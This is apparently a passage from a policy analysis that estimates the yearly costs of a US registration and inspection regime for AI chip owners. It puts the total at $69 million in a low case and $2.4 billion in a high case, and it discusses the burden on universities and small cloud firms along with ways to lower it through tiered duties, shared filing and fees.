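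Its totals allow a rough upper bound on the number of registrants. If three-quarters of the world's 15 million H100-equivalents were American, and the five largest owners held 71% of those, other American owners had about 3.3 million. At 17 per registrant, that would make about 190,000 registrants. The true number is surely far lower, because most of those chips are in much larger clusters.

The number of owners who have to register will probably rise. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that by January 2026 the B300 brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue and the H100 less than a tenth. A server with eight B300s exceeds the limit of 16 H100 equivalents, so many owners would have to register as soon as they bought one.

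### A low and a high estimate

The estimate below uses guesses of 3,000 registrants in the low case and 30,000 in the high case. The hours per registrant, 91 and 333, come from the Commerce Department, and an inspector's hourly cost is the NRC's rate. The other inputs are assumptions, including that each resident inspector works 1,800 hours a year.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Registrants | 3,000 | 30,000 |
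| Hours of paperwork for each, per year | 91 | 333 |
| Operator's cost per hour, with overhead | $120 | $160 |
| Cost of paperwork | $33 million | $1.6 billion |
| Average time between visits | 5 years | 2 years |
| Visits per year | 600 | 15,000 |
| Inspectors' hours per visit, with travel and reports | 60 | 120 |
| Cost per visit, at $337 an hour | $20,220 | $40,440 |
| Cost of visits | $12 million | $607 million |
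| Sites with resident inspectors | 10 | 50 |
| Residents per site | 4 | 5 |
| Cost of residents | $24 million | $152 million |
| Total per year | $69 million | $2.4 billion |

The high total is 34 times the low one, mainly because it is based on ten times as many registrants and nearly four times as much paperwork for each. Counting the owners, which the first census would do anyway, would therefore narrow the range more than refining the other figures.

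The high case is less extravagant than it looks. It assumes a lower cost per visit than the IAEA's average, and its 1,000 visiting inspectors would each have to complete 15 visits a year, more than the average of about 12 for ATF's 722 investigators. The low case assumes 30 visits a year per inspector, which is optimistic, and the cost overrun of Canada's firearms program is another reason to distrust it. Neither total includes the first census, the search for undeclared sites, or lawsuits.

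Even so, both totals are small compared with what the industry spends on chips. American owners had about 11 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. If they bought that many again in a year at $10,000 each, they would spend $110 billion, not counting buildings and power. That pace is slower than the recent trend, and the price is well below that of an H100 because newer chips deliver more computing power per dollar. The low total is about 0.06% of that spending and the high total about 2%.

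### Lost computing time

A physical count takes up very little of the operator's computing time. If inspectors open 60 eight-chip servers and each is offline for half an hour, the operator loses 240 chip-hours, worth $480 at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Re-running 1% of a training run just below the 10^24 FLOP limit would cost about $5,600.

Permanent restrictions that slowed 11 million H100-equivalents by 1% would waste about $1.9 billion of computing a year at the same price, more than all the paperwork would cost in the high case. A regulator should therefore be more reluctant to impose network limits on every data center than to require more paperwork, and could reserve those limits for operators whose records are inconsistent.

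Meters built into the chips might eventually replace some visits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes one design that would take up less than 1% of an H100's area. But it cites an estimate that such controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. In a different design, a security processor handles everything that enters or leaves the chip, and the paper calls its effect on performance an open question. Each percentage point of lost performance would cost nearly $2 billion, so somebody should measure the effect before Congress requires the processor.

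### Who would bear the burden

Paperwork costs the smallest registrants the most relative to the price of their chips, because much of it takes the same time whatever the size of the cluster. The estimated cost is between about $11,000 and $53,000 a year for each registrant. A university laboratory with 17 H100s, which cost about $530,000 at the price Scher and colleagues give, would spend between 2% and 10% of that amount on reporting each year. For a company with 100,000 H100s, even ten times the higher figure would be about 0.02% of the price of its chips.

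A leaked register may also reveal a start-up's whole business plan. If it shows that a three-year-old company has just installed 2,000 chips, competitors learn much more than they would from the same entry for Google.

Small cloud firms would have to check their customers as well as their chips. The Commerce Department allowed 20 minutes for each identity check, so a firm that signs up 1,000 customers a year would need about 333 hours. The law firm Wilson Sonsini objected in *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued* that the department's broad definition of a cloud provider would probably subject smaller companies to complex duties. BSA, a software trade association, also asked for changes to the proposal, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *Software group urges Commerce Dept. to scope foreign reporting requirements* (2024).

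The department considered exempting small firms but rejected the idea because malicious customers could use them. The same reasoning applies to a training ban, since anyone who wanted to avoid questions would rent from exempt providers. Lighter duties for small firms would be safer than an exemption.

In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) argued on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, that computing thresholds may miss high-performing models while burdening open-source projects. The first point is a fair criticism of any fixed FLOP limit. Lowering the limit would catch more of these models but also cover more open-source developers.

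Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets, could leak sensitive information and would give up some benefits of AI, but they consider racing toward superintelligence more dangerous. People who share that view will find $2.4 billion a year cheap, while those who think the danger is imaginary will consider even $69 million a waste. Neither view justifies making a university pay proportionally more than Google, and the rules can be designed to reduce that disparity.

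### Making it cheaper for small owners

The most effective way to cut these costs is to vary the duties with the size of the cluster. Suppose that in the high case, only the 1,000 largest registrants file full reports and receive a visit every year. The other 29,000 spend eight hours a year on a short form and receive a visit every ten years on average. The cost of paperwork then falls from $1.6 billion to $90 million, the cost of visits from $607 million to $158 million, and the total from $2.4 billion to about $400 million. However, a dishonest owner of a small cluster could expect to go years without a visit, and the regulator would have to rely on sellers' reports and tips to decide which of those owners to visit sooner.

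Companies could also file once for several agencies. A data center's owner, address and power capacity would appear on the chip register, the EIA's proposed survey and perhaps a state form. A shared website could collect this information and send each agency only the parts it is allowed to receive. The EIA's confidentiality law restricts what the agency does with the answers it collects, but does not prevent a company from giving the same facts to an AI regulator.

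Automatic reporting would save more time for large operators than for small ones. A large operator's inventory software could send new serial numbers to the register every night, and cloud providers could produce usage reports from their billing records. The regulator could give small owners a free program that reads the serial numbers from their servers. These tools would prevent many typing errors, but not deliberate false reporting.

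Legislators also have to decide who pays for the regulator. A flat fee at the DEA's rate of $296 would raise only $9 million from 30,000 registrants. A fee per H100-equivalent would be fairer. It would need to be about $3 a year in the low case and $67 in the high case to cover all visits and resident inspectors. At $67, a laboratory with 17 H100s would pay about $1,150 and a company with 100,000 would pay $6.7 million, somewhat more than a power reactor pays the NRC.

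Universities could be exempted from fees. Most licensees with non-power nuclear facilities, a class that includes university research reactors, are exempt from the NRC's annual fees, and the agency is using fee relief to keep charges stable for the rest (NRC, 2026). Congress could also reimburse universities for the paperwork. In the low case of 91 hours each, reimbursing 500 university departments would cost about $5.5 million a year, roughly the price of 11 clusters at the registration threshold.
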